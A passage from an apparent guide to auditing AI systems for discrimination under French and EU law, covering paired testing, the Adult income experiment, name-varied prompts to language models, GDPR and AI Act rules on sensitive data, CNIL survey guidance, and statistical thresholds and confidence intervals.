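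A criminal case needs a real victim, although the reference profile used for comparison may be invented. Calvès cites a 2006 circular in which the French justice ministry ruled out convictions based on applicants who were fictitious or had lied about who they were, because in those cases nobody had actually been refused. An auditor who invents both profiles can therefore find a fault in a model, but will not have the victim needed for a prosecution.

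The offence requires intent, which judges can infer from the facts. This is easier when a doorman turns away one group and admits the next than when a bank's software gives different answers. The software test shows that the output depends on the protected ground, but not that anyone at the bank intended it to.

Since 2017, Article 4 of the Law of 27 May 2008 has provided that, in civil cases, a respondent can be liable if the tester suffered harm, even if the tester wanted to expose discrimination. A difference in how the two profiles are treated can help raise a presumption of discrimination. Calvès notes that some appeal courts have accepted a single test in criminal cases, while the Constitutional Council has said that the facts behind a presumption in housing cases must be "precise and concordant". Di Folco describes a test as one piece of evidence among others. Neven, Ringelheim and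 van der Plancke (2022) examine the power of Belgian federal labour inspectors to run tests themselves.

### Running the same file twice

Human testers can never present two candidates who differ only in the protected ground. Calvès points out that two identical files would make an employer suspicious, and that face-to-face tests also measure differences in personality. An auditor with access to a model avoids both problems by running the same file twice and changing only the protected ground. Let s be the protected ground and x the rest of the person's file. The auditor compares the model's decision f(x, s) with f(x, s′), where s′ is the other value of the ground. In 2018, Besse and colleagues proposed doing this for everyone in a test sample.

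Paired testing works well when the model uses the protected ground directly. If the model does not receive that field, both profiles in a pair always get the same decision, so the model passes. The lender that accepts 80% of permanent staff and 30% of temporary staff would therefore pass for all 200 applicants, despite its impact ratio of 0.71.

### The Adult income experiment

In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters using the Adult dataset, which describes about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census. The models predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for a bank's loan decision.

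The data contained large income differences by sex and race before anyone trained a model. The proportion of women with high incomes was 0.3597 times the proportion of men (95% confidence interval 0.3428 to 0.3765). For people recorded as non-Caucasian compared with Caucasian, the ratio was 0.6006 (95% confidence interval 0.5662 to 0.6350). These ratios compare base rates, so a perfect predictor would reproduce them. About 24% of people in the data had high incomes, or roughly 30% of men and 11% of women.

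Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model:

- **Logistic regression** adds up weighted variables to estimate a probability.
- **A decision tree** asks a series of questions, here at most five deep.
- **Gradient boosting** combines many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
- **A neural network** passes the variables through layers of simple calculations, four in this case.

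Each model was trained and tested ten times, with a different tenth of the data held back for testing each time. Gradient boosting was the most accurate on average.

All four models had a lower impact ratio for gender than the data did, so they widened the existing gap. All except the decision tree also widened the gap for ethnic origin. Besse and colleagues show the models' ratios in box plots, which make the direction clear but don't give exact figures. The models missed many people with high incomes, more so for women than for men. The results hardly changed when the researchers cut the number of men from 32,650 to 16,192 to match the number of women, so having fewer women in the data was not the main cause.

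They then deleted gender and retrained three of the models, leaving out the neural network. Accuracy and impact ratios barely changed. A model can recover much of the same information from the remaining variables, which included occupation, weekly hours and marital status. Besse and colleagues say that EU data protection law recommends deleting the variable, but the law's general ban on processing special category data does not cover sex.

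Paired testing did not reveal the gap either. To make the point as strongly as possible, the researchers built a classifier that nobody could catch with such a test. It runs each person's file once as a woman and once as a man, and returns the better answer:

g(x) = max{f(x, woman), f(x, man)}

Changing the gender on a file cannot change the result, because the classifier makes a prediction with each value. Its error rates and impact ratios were still close to those of the original models. This suggests that the two predictions agreed for most people and that the other variables produced the disparity.

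The experiment shows that a model can treat every pair of files identically and still select far fewer women. It does not establish that the remaining gap is unlawful, because income is a poor substitute for repayment and a real lender could try to justify the variables it used. A claimant would present the gap as indirect discrimination, or as direct discrimination if one of the variables was inseparable from sex.

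A paired test can detect a model that responds to the protected ground itself, but not a disparity that comes through other variables. *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA* (Besse, 2022) is therefore too broad in concluding that testing is "blind" when faced with an algorithm.

### What would repair the test

The Adult data also show why changing one field may not be enough. The original file includes a family relationship variable, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which Besse and colleagues removed as redundant. If a developer had kept it, an auditor who changed only a married man's gender to female would have left him listed as a "husband", and the model could still have used that value as a proxy for his original sex.

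Besse and colleagues suggest comparing each person with the closest counterpart of the other sex, while letting the variables that depend on sex change too. They point to methods based on optimal transport, which match members of two groups so that the total difference between matched people is as small as possible. This matching requires a measure of distance between people, and it does not by itself show the causal effect of sex.

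Counterfactual fairness is meant to test whether a person would have received the same decision if they had been born into another group, including any effect on their other characteristics. Kalliri concerned the Greek police's minimum height of 1.70 metres. If a woman who is 1.65 metres tall changed only the sex on her form, the police would still refuse her, so the rule passes a paired test. But if she had been born a man, she would probably have been taller and might have been accepted. To make this comparison, the auditor has to estimate how sex affects height.

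Biology makes that fairly easy, but the causes of employment patterns are harder to establish. In the lending example, each group has 100 members, and 80 in group A and 40 in group B have permanent jobs. The lender accepts 70 people from A and 50 from B. The number of people from B it would have accepted if they had belonged to A depends on how much of the difference in permanent employment the auditor attributes to group membership.

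| Auditor's assumption | Members of B who would have permanent jobs | Members of B the lender would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership has no effect on contract type | 40 | 50 |
| It explains half the difference | 60 | 60 |
| It explains the whole difference | 80 | 70 |

The lender satisfies counterfactual fairness under the first assumption but not under the other two. Its records fit all three equally well, because they show who has which contract but not why.

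Choosing what to change also means deciding who is comparable, which is a legal question. An auditor who keeps the contract fixed treats two applicants as comparable only if they have the same type of job. This may be right for a direct discrimination claim if job type is relevant to the loan. An auditor who lets the contract change treats job type as part of the disadvantage of belonging to B. This is closer to indirect discrimination, but Bilka showed that a claimant in such a case does not have to explain why the groups differ. A simple comparison of 70 acceptances with 50 would therefore help that claimant more than a disputed causal model.

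Sometimes no comparison makes sense, as when an auditor changes a pregnant applicant's sex to male and the file no longer describes a possible person. In Dekker, the Court of Justice found direct discrimination without requiring a comparable man.

Individual fairness, as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues define it, avoids the causal model but needs an agreed measure of similarity. The difference between two people's probabilities of acceptance must not exceed the distance between them on that measure. Suppose a permanent employee and a temporary employee with a clean payment record each have a 90% chance of repaying, and a lender accepts the first with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 30%. If similarity means the chance of repayment, the distance between them is zero and the lender has broken the rule. If the measure puts people with different contracts at least 0.5 apart,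 the lender has complied.

Setting that distance is again a legal judgement about who is comparable, like the one the Court made in CHEZ. An auditor can propose and explain a measure of similarity, but a court may reject it.

### Varying names in prompts to language models

Paired tests are well suited to large language models, which generate text and can infer a person's likely sex or origin from a name. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women. The researchers inserted each name into 42 prompts about buying goods, salary offers, elections, chess and sport. For example, they asked how much to offer a named seller for a bicycle. They ran every combination 100 times because a model's answers to the same question can vary, and collected 168,000 answers.

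GPT-4, the main model, usually gave less favourable answers for names associated with Black people and with women, and the least favourable for names associated with Black women. It suggested lower opening offers for bicycles and cars when the seller had a name associated with Black people, but it favoured Black athletes in the basketball prompts. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, showed similar patterns.

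The amount of information in the prompt greatly affected the gap. Adding a verbal description sometimes reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. For a house sale, adding details created a racial gap. Adding a number to guide the answer, such as an estimated market price, removed the gap in most scenarios. An audit should therefore use the same prompts and supporting information that the firm uses.

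The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them, so the results do not describe current models. The results do not describe every use of the older models either. Salinas and colleagues cite one study that found no bias by race or gender in matching CVs to jobs, and two that found bias in favour of minorities. They suggest that the first study may have missed small differences because it recorded only yes-or-no answers. An auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, because a small penalty for one group changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off.

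Salinas and colleagues think their results best support a US disparate-impact claim, because they changed names rather than race itself and doubt that an algorithm can have the intent that disparate treatment requires. But a claimant would still need to show a gap in outcomes among real applicants or employees, which an audit with invented people cannot do.

In Europe, the same evidence fits direct discrimination better, because a civil claimant does not have to prove intent. If a recruiter's system suggests a lower salary when only the name changes, that could support a presumption that sex or ethnic origin influenced the result. The recruiter might reply that a name is an imperfect proxy for origin.

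The question is simpler in France, where the family name is itself a protected ground. Salinas and colleagues changed first names and surnames (Washington and Becker) together. A French auditor should also change them separately, because a difference caused by the surname alone would fall under that ground, while one caused by the first name would have to count as evidence about sex or origin. The claim must also concern a decision that the law covers, such as a salary offer, and a prediction about a chess match would not normally qualify.

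### When to use a paired test

An auditor should run paired tests whenever a system receives a protected ground or material that may reveal one, such as a CV, a photograph or free text. Paired tests are also useful when one person complains, because the auditor can rerun that person's file. Outsiders can test a system through its public application form without seeing the model, but their results will be less certain because the firm may have changed the system between the two applications.

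The test should cover many real files and run in both directions, from A to B and from B to A. The auditor should report how many people gained and how many lost from the change, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. If the system's answers vary at random, the auditor should run each file several times. The auditor should also remove contradictions, such as a woman listed as a "husband", and record every other field changed to do so. If the firm retrains the model or edits its prompts, it needs to run the test again.

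A consistent difference is strong evidence that the protected ground, or the name used to signal it, affected the output. Finding no difference shows only that the change did not affect the model's output for those files. This helps a firm accused of using the ground directly, but it does not rule out a proxy elsewhere in the file or answer a claim of indirect discrimination.

A paired test can use invented names and so avoid collecting anyone's ethnic origin, but an auditor who compares real applicants by ethnic origin needs a lawful way to obtain or estimate that information for each of them.

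## Obtaining data on protected grounds in France and the EU

Firms often do not know which groups their customers or applicants belong to. According to Chhun and colleagues, most of the financial firms in the ACPR's 2025 workshops collected little beyond customers' sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance products. These firms can compare men with women using their own files, but they must obtain data whose use the law restricts before they can compare ethnic or religious groups.

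### Which protected grounds are special category data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which French texts usually call sensitive data. Chhun and colleagues compare these categories with the protected grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter, and the two lists only partly overlap.

| Ground or type of data | Protected ground in the Charter | Special category data |
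|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin, religion or belief, political opinions, sexual orientation, genetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Health and disability | Disability | Health, which can include disability |
| Trade union membership, biometric data | No | Yes |
| Sex, age, nationality, language, social origin, wealth | Yes | No |

French law protects people against discrimination based on their health or union activities, so an auditor in France should treat both as protected grounds.

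Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but the GDPR still requires a firm to have a legal basis and a defined purpose for processing them, and to process no more data than that purpose needs. An audit does not require the model to use either. The firm can run the model without the sex column and match sex to the decisions afterwards. An insurer can do this even though the Test-Achats ruling prevents it from setting prices by sex.

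### What the GDPR and the AI Act permit

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a firm to have a legal basis for processing any personal data. Article 9 also forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. The exceptions most useful to an auditor are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The AI Act provides such a law. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary for the bias examination that the Act requires, and the provider must meet six conditions:

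- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- **(b)** Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c)** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- **(d)** The provider does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
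- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** The provider's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The conditions are essentially unchanged, but more firms can now use the permission. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A motor insurer can therefore rely on it for a pricing model that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

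The extension also helps firms that monitor a system in use. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, a study of hiring software, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) interpret the old permission as covering only the period before launch. A deployer can now rely on Article 4a(2) instead. A vendor that sells a high-risk system without using it is in a weaker position, because its permission in Article 4a(1) still refers to examining training, validation and testing data.

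An outside auditor may count as an "other party" under condition (d), even when working on the firm's instructions. It is therefore safer for the firm's staff to run the tests and give the auditor only totals for each group. Condition (e) requires the firm to delete the personal data, so nobody can rerun the tests years later. The firm should save the counts and the code before deleting the data.

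Article 4a also does not require anyone to disclose their religion or origin, so a firm that lacks this information still has to ask for it or infer it.

### What the Constitutional Council forbade in 2007

France limits data on ethnic origin further. In 2007 two members of parliament who also sat on the CNIL, the data protection authority, added an article to an immigration bill. The article would have let researchers record ethnic or racial origin in studies of discrimination, with the CNIL's authorisation replacing each person's consent (Möschel 2009, *Race judicata*).

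On 15 November 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws against the Constitution, struck the article down because it had no connection with the rest of the bill. The Council added, though its decision did not depend on this, that studies of diversity, discrimination and integration may use objective data but "cannot be based on ethnicity or race" without infringing Article 1 of the Constitution. Article 1 guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

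The Council did not forbid research into discrimination by origin. According to its official commentary, researchers may use objective data, such as a person's name, geographic origin or nationality before becoming French, and some subjective data, such as a "feeling of belonging". Möschel notes that the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation and finds the line between permitted and forbidden data hard to draw.

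The CNIL nonetheless treats the remark as a ban on collecting data on people's real or supposed ethnic or racial group in diversity studies. Its *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), on diversity surveys at work, gives examples of permitted and prohibited questions.

| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Where were you born? (Mainland France, overseas France, elsewhere in Europe, outside Europe) | Which of these ethnic groups do you belong to? (Asian, Latin American, Arab, Scandinavian and so on) |
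| What was your nationality at birth? | What is your racial origin? |
| How do you think others perceive you? (For example, as coming from mainland France, Africa or Asia) | What race do you belong to? |
| Do you think you belong to a group that is treated unequally in France because of origin or skin colour? | |

As Möschel warned, there is little difference between asking how others perceive a person's origin and classifying that person by ethnicity. An employee may say that others see her as coming from Asia, but the employer may not ask her to tick "Asian" as an ethnic group. The CNIL prefers open questions about perception, because a list of answers could look like an ethnic classification. The auditor must then sort the replies into groups, which could recreate the classification that the CNIL wants to avoid.

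The decision has no effect on how an employer words questions about religion, disability or sexual orientation, although the GDPR still restricts the answers.

It is unclear whether Article 4a lets a French firm go further. EU regulations take precedence over conflicting national law, so a firm could argue that it may now use ethnic categories to test an AI system. But it would have to show under condition (a) that birthplace or nationality at birth would not have been enough. Chhun and colleagues think firms can collect more sensitive data to combat discrimination if the safeguards are in place. For ethnic origin in France, a firm should use the questions the CNIL permits unless the CNIL or a court approves something broader.

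### How the routes compare

| Route | Legal basis | Main source of error | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Legitimate interest, plus explicit consent for special category data | People who answer differ from those who don't | Can shrink, widen or reverse it |
| Birthplace or nationality | Usually legitimate interest | Children of immigrants may count as members of the majority | Usually shrinks it |
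| Inference from names | Explicit consent or Article 4a | Wrong labels | Shrinks it if the errors are unrelated to the decision; otherwise can distort it either way |
| Inference from neighbourhoods | Probably the same as for names, if the aim is to infer ethnic origin | The label describes the area, not the person | Can mix the effect of origin with that of residence |
| Trusted third party | Legitimate interest and explicit consent, as for a survey | Missing answers, and small groups left out | As for a survey; gaps affecting small groups may disappear |
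| Encrypted joint computation | Explicit consent given to a third party | Missing answers | As for a survey |

Legitimate interest is a GDPR legal basis that lets a firm process personal data for a genuine need, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that need.

### Voluntary surveys

The CNIL's recommendation covers questionnaires that employers give to their own staff. A bank that wants to survey loan applicants can use the recommendation's safeguards but must do its own legal analysis.

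The CNIL advises employers to rely on legitimate interest rather than consent for the survey as a whole, because employees may find it hard to refuse. However, it considers explicit consent the only exception that allows such a survey to collect special category data. Employees must therefore be free to skip any question, and the employer may not reward or penalise them for their choice. The CNIL also warns against keeping a list of who took part. The employer may use the answers only for collective measures, never for decisions about individuals.

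The CNIL recommends anonymous surveys where possible, and the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous answers. But an auditor cannot match such answers to a model's decisions. The survey can show, for example, that 12% of staff were born outside Europe, but not whether the promotion software selects them less often, unless it includes questions about outcomes. Otherwise, the auditor needs pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name but which are still personal data. The CNIL suggests that six months after the survey closes is long enough to keep individual answers. The employer may keep anonymous totals indefinitely.

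Missing answers can make the result misleading. For example, suppose the lender accepts 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. In A, half of the accepted applicants and half of those refused answer the survey, so 35 of the 50 respondents were accepted. In B, 30 of the 50 accepted applicants answer, but only 10 of the 50 refused do. The survey shows acceptance rates of 70% for A and 75% for B, which reverses the real disparity. The auditor can see that the survey may be skewed without knowing the group of anyone who didn't answer, because 72% of respondents got loans, compared with 60% of all applicants.

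### Birthplace and nationality

*Mesurer pour progresser vers l'égalité des chances* (2012), a pre-GDPR guide for employers by the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits, does not treat birthplace, nationality, language or address as sensitive data. Employers must still justify collecting each of them. That justification matters more since 2022, when the Court of Justice held that data can fall into a special category if they indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. In that case, a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Birthplace might also fall into a special category if an employer collects it specifically to work out a person's ethnic origin.

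Birthplace is also an imperfect measure of ethnic origin. An applicant born in Lyon to Moroccan parents counts as French-born, while one born in Rabat to French diplomats counts as foreign-born. If the lender disadvantages people of Moroccan origin wherever they were born, including those born in France in the comparison group lowers that group's selection rate and makes the gap look smaller. Asking about the parents' birthplace and nationality at birth, which the CNIL allows, reduces the error.

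Broad categories can also hide bad results for one group behind good results for another. "Born outside Europe", for example, combines people from Morocco, Vietnam and Canada. In Jyske Finans, the Danish car-loan case, the Court of Justice also refused to equate country of birth with ethnic origin. Birthplace figures are more directly relevant under French law, which protects "origin" as a separate ground.

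### Names and neighbourhoods

Software can estimate a person's likely origin from a first name or surname. The CNIL and Défenseur des droits classify this as processing sensitive data, even if a firm publishes only totals. Their guide gives the criminal penalty for unlawful processing of sensitive data as up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. The Constitutional Council's commentary lists names among the objective data that studies may use, but a study that satisfies the Constitution can still need an exception under data protection law.

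Suppose the lender that accepts 70 people from A and 50 from B has no record of applicants' groups. An auditor infers each applicant's group from their name and misclassifies 20% of each group, with errors equally common among accepted and refused applicants.

| Label from the name | Actually in A | Actually in B | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, of whom 56 accepted | 20, of whom 10 accepted | 66% |
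| B | 20, of whom 14 accepted | 80, of whom 40 accepted | 54% |

The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20, and the impact ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.71. The lender therefore passes the four-fifths test only because of labelling errors.

If a is the share of people labelled A who belong to A, and b the share of people labelled B who belong to B, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

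Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An auditor who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap. Estimating a and b requires a sample of people whose groups are known, so the auditor still has to ask some people which group they belong to.

Labelling errors distort the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose there are 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the software mislabels 10% of each group. It labels 90 members of B correctly but also labels 90 members of A as B, so half the people it labels B are actually from A. The measured gap is then about 10 points when the true gap is 20. A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" is therefore not enough to judge the method.

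The formula fails when labelling errors are related to the decision. Suppose only 60 of B's 100 members have distinctive names, and the lender accepts 24 of them. It accepts 26 of the other 40, whom the auditor labels as A. The measured acceptance rates are 40% for B and 69% for A, a gap of 29 points, while the true gap for B as a whole is 20. The larger gap may show that applicants with distinctive names fare worse, which matters in France because the family name is itself a protected ground.

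When an auditor uses neighbourhood to estimate origin, the errors are often related to the decision because many models use the applicant's address. If the lender marks down a district where many members of B live, the auditor may attribute the whole effect to origin, even though it also reaches members of A in that district and misses members of B who live elsewhere. In France, place of residence is also a protected ground, so the auditor can compare districts directly. A claim about ethnic origin would still need evidence about who lives there or why the lender uses the address.

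### Trusted third parties and encrypted computation

A trusted third party is an outside organisation that collects survey answers and returns only group totals to the firm. The CNIL recommends using one for workplace surveys but does not require it. The firm can send the third party its decisions under coded identifiers, so that the third party can compare outcomes by group without the firm seeing anyone's origin or religion.

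People who would not tell an employer about a disability may tell a third party such as a research centre, but it cannot make them answer. It may also agree to withhold results for very small groups to protect anonymity. The report could then omit a disparity affecting older women born outside Europe, even if the figures for women as a whole are accurate.

This route works best with explicit consent. If the firm relies on Article 4a instead, sending special category data to the third party appears to breach condition (d).

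With encrypted joint computation, two organisations can calculate a result without either seeing the other's data. He and colleagues designed a version for hiring with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. It works as follows:

1. After applying for a job, a candidate can go to a separate page run by a third party and give details such as ethnic origin.
2. The third party converts the answer into a number and splits it into two random-looking parts. For example, if group B has the code 2 and the random number is 5,731, the parts are 5,733 and −5,731.
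3. The hiring company receives one part and the third party keeps the other. The third party then deletes the original answer and the random number.
4. The two organisations' computers combine the parts in encrypted form, match them to the hiring decisions, and produce only results for each group.

Candidates who decline to answer receive a dummy code split in the same way, so the company cannot tell who took part. He and his colleagues think candidates are more likely to consent freely to an independent third party than to an employer. In their legal analysis, they say the third party should ask only after candidates know the result of their application. In their description of the protocol, however, candidates go to the page after they apply, so a company adopting it should settle the timing first. Asking later may reduce the pressure to consent, but rejected candidates may be less willing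 to help, which could cause the same kind of error as in the survey example.

In a test on synthetic data, the encrypted calculations matched ordinary ones almost exactly. The company also built a demonstrator on its own systems, and the evaluation covered more than 1.7 million applications. These results suggest that the method is technically feasible, but they cannot show that enough candidates will volunteer or that the volunteers will be representative.

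The protection depends on the two organisations following the protocol and not pooling their parts. The published totals can also reveal an individual's outcome. If only one person from a group applied for a job, a selection rate of 0% for that group shows that this person was not selected. A minimum group size is therefore necessary for privacy as well as for reliable statistics.

### Employers' demographic reports in the United States

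American regulators have long required employers to report data that French employers are not allowed to request. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees have had to file an annual EEO-1 report counting their employees by job category, race and sex. Some smaller federal contractors originally had to file it too. Other reports cover unions, apprenticeship programmes, state and local governments, schools and universities.

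These figures contain errors too. Until a change announced in 2005, the preferred method was for employers to judge an employee's race by sight. Since then, it has been to ask the employee. The EEO-1 also counts employees, not applicants, so it can show that few Black employees are managers but not how many applied or were qualified. To calculate selection rates, an auditor needs the employer's own hiring and promotion records.

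In its July 2026 proposal to end these reports, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission argues that making every large employer classify workers by race, without any allegation of discrimination, may be unconstitutional and may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures. The proposal would also repeal the record-keeping rules for the reports, though the agency would still request such data when investigating a particular charge. Regulators would lose a routine way to spot patterns that no individual worker can see.

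The agency's argument resembles the French one in treating racial classification as a threat to equality. But the agency objects to compulsory reporting when there is no specific allegation, while the French Constitutional Council objected to any use of ethnic and racial categories as a basis for such studies. Even if the proposal becomes final, American employers could still ask workers and applicants about race and use the answers in an audit.

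## Setting comparison groups, thresholds and margins of error

An auditor who has chosen a measure and obtained data on protected grounds still has to decide whose outcomes to count, how large a gap matters and whether chance could explain it. Any of these decisions can turn a failing result into a passing one on the same records.

### Choosing the pool

Suppose a lender operates in a town with 10,000 adult men and 10,000 adult women. In one year, 1,000 men and 600 women apply for a loan. The lender turns away anyone below a minimum income, which leaves 900 men and 420 women. Its model then accepts 70% of each group.

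| Pool | Men accepted | Women accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who meet the income rule | 630 of 900 (70%) | 294 of 420 (70%) | 1.00 |
| All applicants | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 294 of 600 (49%) | 0.78 |
| All adults in the town | 630 of 10,000 (6.3%) | 294 of 10,000 (2.9%) | 0.47 |

All three ratios are correct, but they describe different practices. The first covers the model alone, and the second covers the model and the income rule together. The third also reflects the lender's advertising, its choice of products and any difference in demand unrelated to the lender.

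Wachter and colleagues explain that in EU law, the rule a claimant challenges determines whom to compare. The Court of Justice held this in Allonby (2004), and in Voß (2007) it therefore rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the rule in question applied throughout Germany. The reach of an online firm is harder to define. For a job at Amazon, Wachter and colleagues think a case could be made for using the world's population, all applicants, or only the qualified applicants.

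A woman who challenges the lender's income rule should compare men and women among all applicants, not only among those who met it. If the lender publishes its minimum income, some women who fall below it will not apply, so even the figures for all applicants will understate the rule's effect. The auditor can then use income statistics to estimate how many potential borrowers of each sex the rule would exclude.

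Figures for the whole population are weak evidence against a model, but they can show which groups are missing from a firm's customers. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme example of an insurer that accepts only men. Its price list could set the same prices for men and women even though it has no female customers.

The auditor should also fix the period the audit covers and decide whether to count people or applications. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, includes a comparison of hospital readmissions by race that used 43 stays by 38 patients in one group and 31 stays by 24 patients in the other. An auditor who treats repeated records of one person as independent evidence will calculate too small a margin of error.

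### Where the 0.8 threshold fails

The four-fifths rule began as a US enforcement agency's rule of thumb, but auditors elsewhere still use its threshold. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific reason why a 20% difference should separate fair from unfair results in general. But they slightly misstate the rule by saying that the number of men who get a loan must not exceed the number of women by more than 20%. The rule compares acceptance rates, and it allows the men's rate to be up to 25% higher than the women's, as when a lender accepts 50% of men and 40% of women.

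In a small sample, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. If an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. If the employer had picked seven of the twenty candidates at random, it would have picked three or fewer women half the time.

In a large sample, a clear disparity can satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 45% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold, but the gap is about seven standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. At the men's rate, the employer would have selected 500 more women.

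As the figures for Spanish domestic workers showed, the impact ratio can also hide a large difference when few people lose out. If a lender accepts 96% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.98, but it refuses women twice as often as men. Chhun and colleagues make the same point about consumer credit with an acceptance rate of around 95%. If a lender accepts 95% of men, it fails the four-fifths test only when it accepts fewer than 76% of women, which means it refuses more than 24% of women compared with 5% of men.

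### Calculating a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true ratio that are reasonably compatible with the data. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Even an auditor who has every decision from the past year needs an interval, because EU law also covers the effect a practice would have on future applicants.

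Let n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of people in the two groups, x<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>B</sub> the numbers selected, and R the impact ratio. First calculate

s = √(1/x<sub>B</sub> − 1/n<sub>B</sub> + 1/x<sub>A</sub> − 1/n<sub>A</sub>)

The interval then runs from R / e<sup>1.96s</sup> to R × e<sup>1.96s</sup>. For the loan model that accepts 55 of 100 people in group B and 76 of 100 in group A, s is 0.106 and e<sup>1.96s</sup> is 1.23. The ratio is 0.72, so the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.89. The same formula gives an interval for the ratio of refusal rates if x stands for the number refused.

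Besse and colleagues use a slightly different method, which amounts to R ± 1.96 × R × s. They checked it on the Adult income data by bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 1,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the ratio for each. The two intervals were almost identical, at 0.349 to 0.384 and 0.349 to 0.385. That dataset has tens of thousands of people, but for the employer that selected 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, their formula gives an interval from −0.16 to 1.66, although a ratio cannot be negative. The formula with e avoids this problem, but it is also only approximate in very small samples, where an exact method such as Fisher's test is safer.

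The table gives the results for all four examples, assuming 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the one with high acceptance rates. In the last row, group B takes the place of women.

| Selected, women / men | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Women's refusal rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 / 4 of 10 | 10 (−32 to 52) | 0.75 (0.22 to 2.52) | 1.17 (0.61 to 2.23) |
| 4,500 of 10,000 / 5,000 of 10,000 | 5 (3.6 to 6.4) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.13) |
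| 960 of 1,000 / 980 of 1,000 | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) | 0.98 (0.96 to 0.99) | 2.00 (1.18 to 3.40) |
| 55 of 100 / 76 of 100 | 21 (8 to 34) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) | 1.88 (1.24 to 2.83) |

An audit report should give the counts and all three comparisons with their intervals. A significance test alone is not enough, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant with enough data.

The auditor must also decide which value to compare the interval with. In a German credit dataset, Besse and colleagues found an impact ratio by origin of 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They concluded that discrimination could not be shown, because the ratio was not significantly below 0.8. But 0.8 has no legal force in Germany. The whole interval lies below 1, so the data show a disparity, and a court would have to decide whether it was large enough to matter.

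When an interval contains the chosen threshold, the result is inconclusive. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) applies this idea to changes in a disparity after a firm updates its model. The auditor sets a margin, for example half a percentage point, and reports an increase or reduction only if the whole interval lies beyond it. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the auditor reports no material change. Any other result is inconclusive. According to the paper, these margins do not determine whether the remaining disparity is acceptable.

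It also warns that conclusive results can be wrong more than the usual 5% of the time. If 5% of all audits reach a wrong conclusion and 20% reach any conclusion, a quarter of those conclusions are wrong.

Borderline results can also change with the numerical settings used to run a model. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In one set of comparisons, 17 pass-or-fail verdicts had an interval that contained the threshold of 0.05, and 6 of them changed, while none of the other 43 verdicts did.

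### Groups defined by two grounds

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each combination of sex and age group.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60% |
| Men accepted | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Separate checks by sex and by age both give an impact ratio of 1.00, yet the lender accepts young women half as often as young men. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to obtain a particular result. In the ACPR's workshops, financial firms almost always tested one ground at a time. Chhun and colleagues encourage firms to test combinations too, and consider this manageable because most firms hold data on only two or three grounds.

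Combining grounds quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, six age bands and five regions of birth make 60 groups, so 1,800 applicants would average 30 per group. Chhun and colleagues say the common minimum of 30 people guarantees nothing, and that the right minimum depends on the population and the gap the auditor wants to detect. *Same Model, Different People* required at least 100 records to compare selection rates, plus at least 30 people with the outcome and 30 without it to compare error rates.

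For a group in which the auditor finds no significant gap, Chhun and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest gap that the test could have detected. If p is the overall selection rate, a standard approximation for a gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>))

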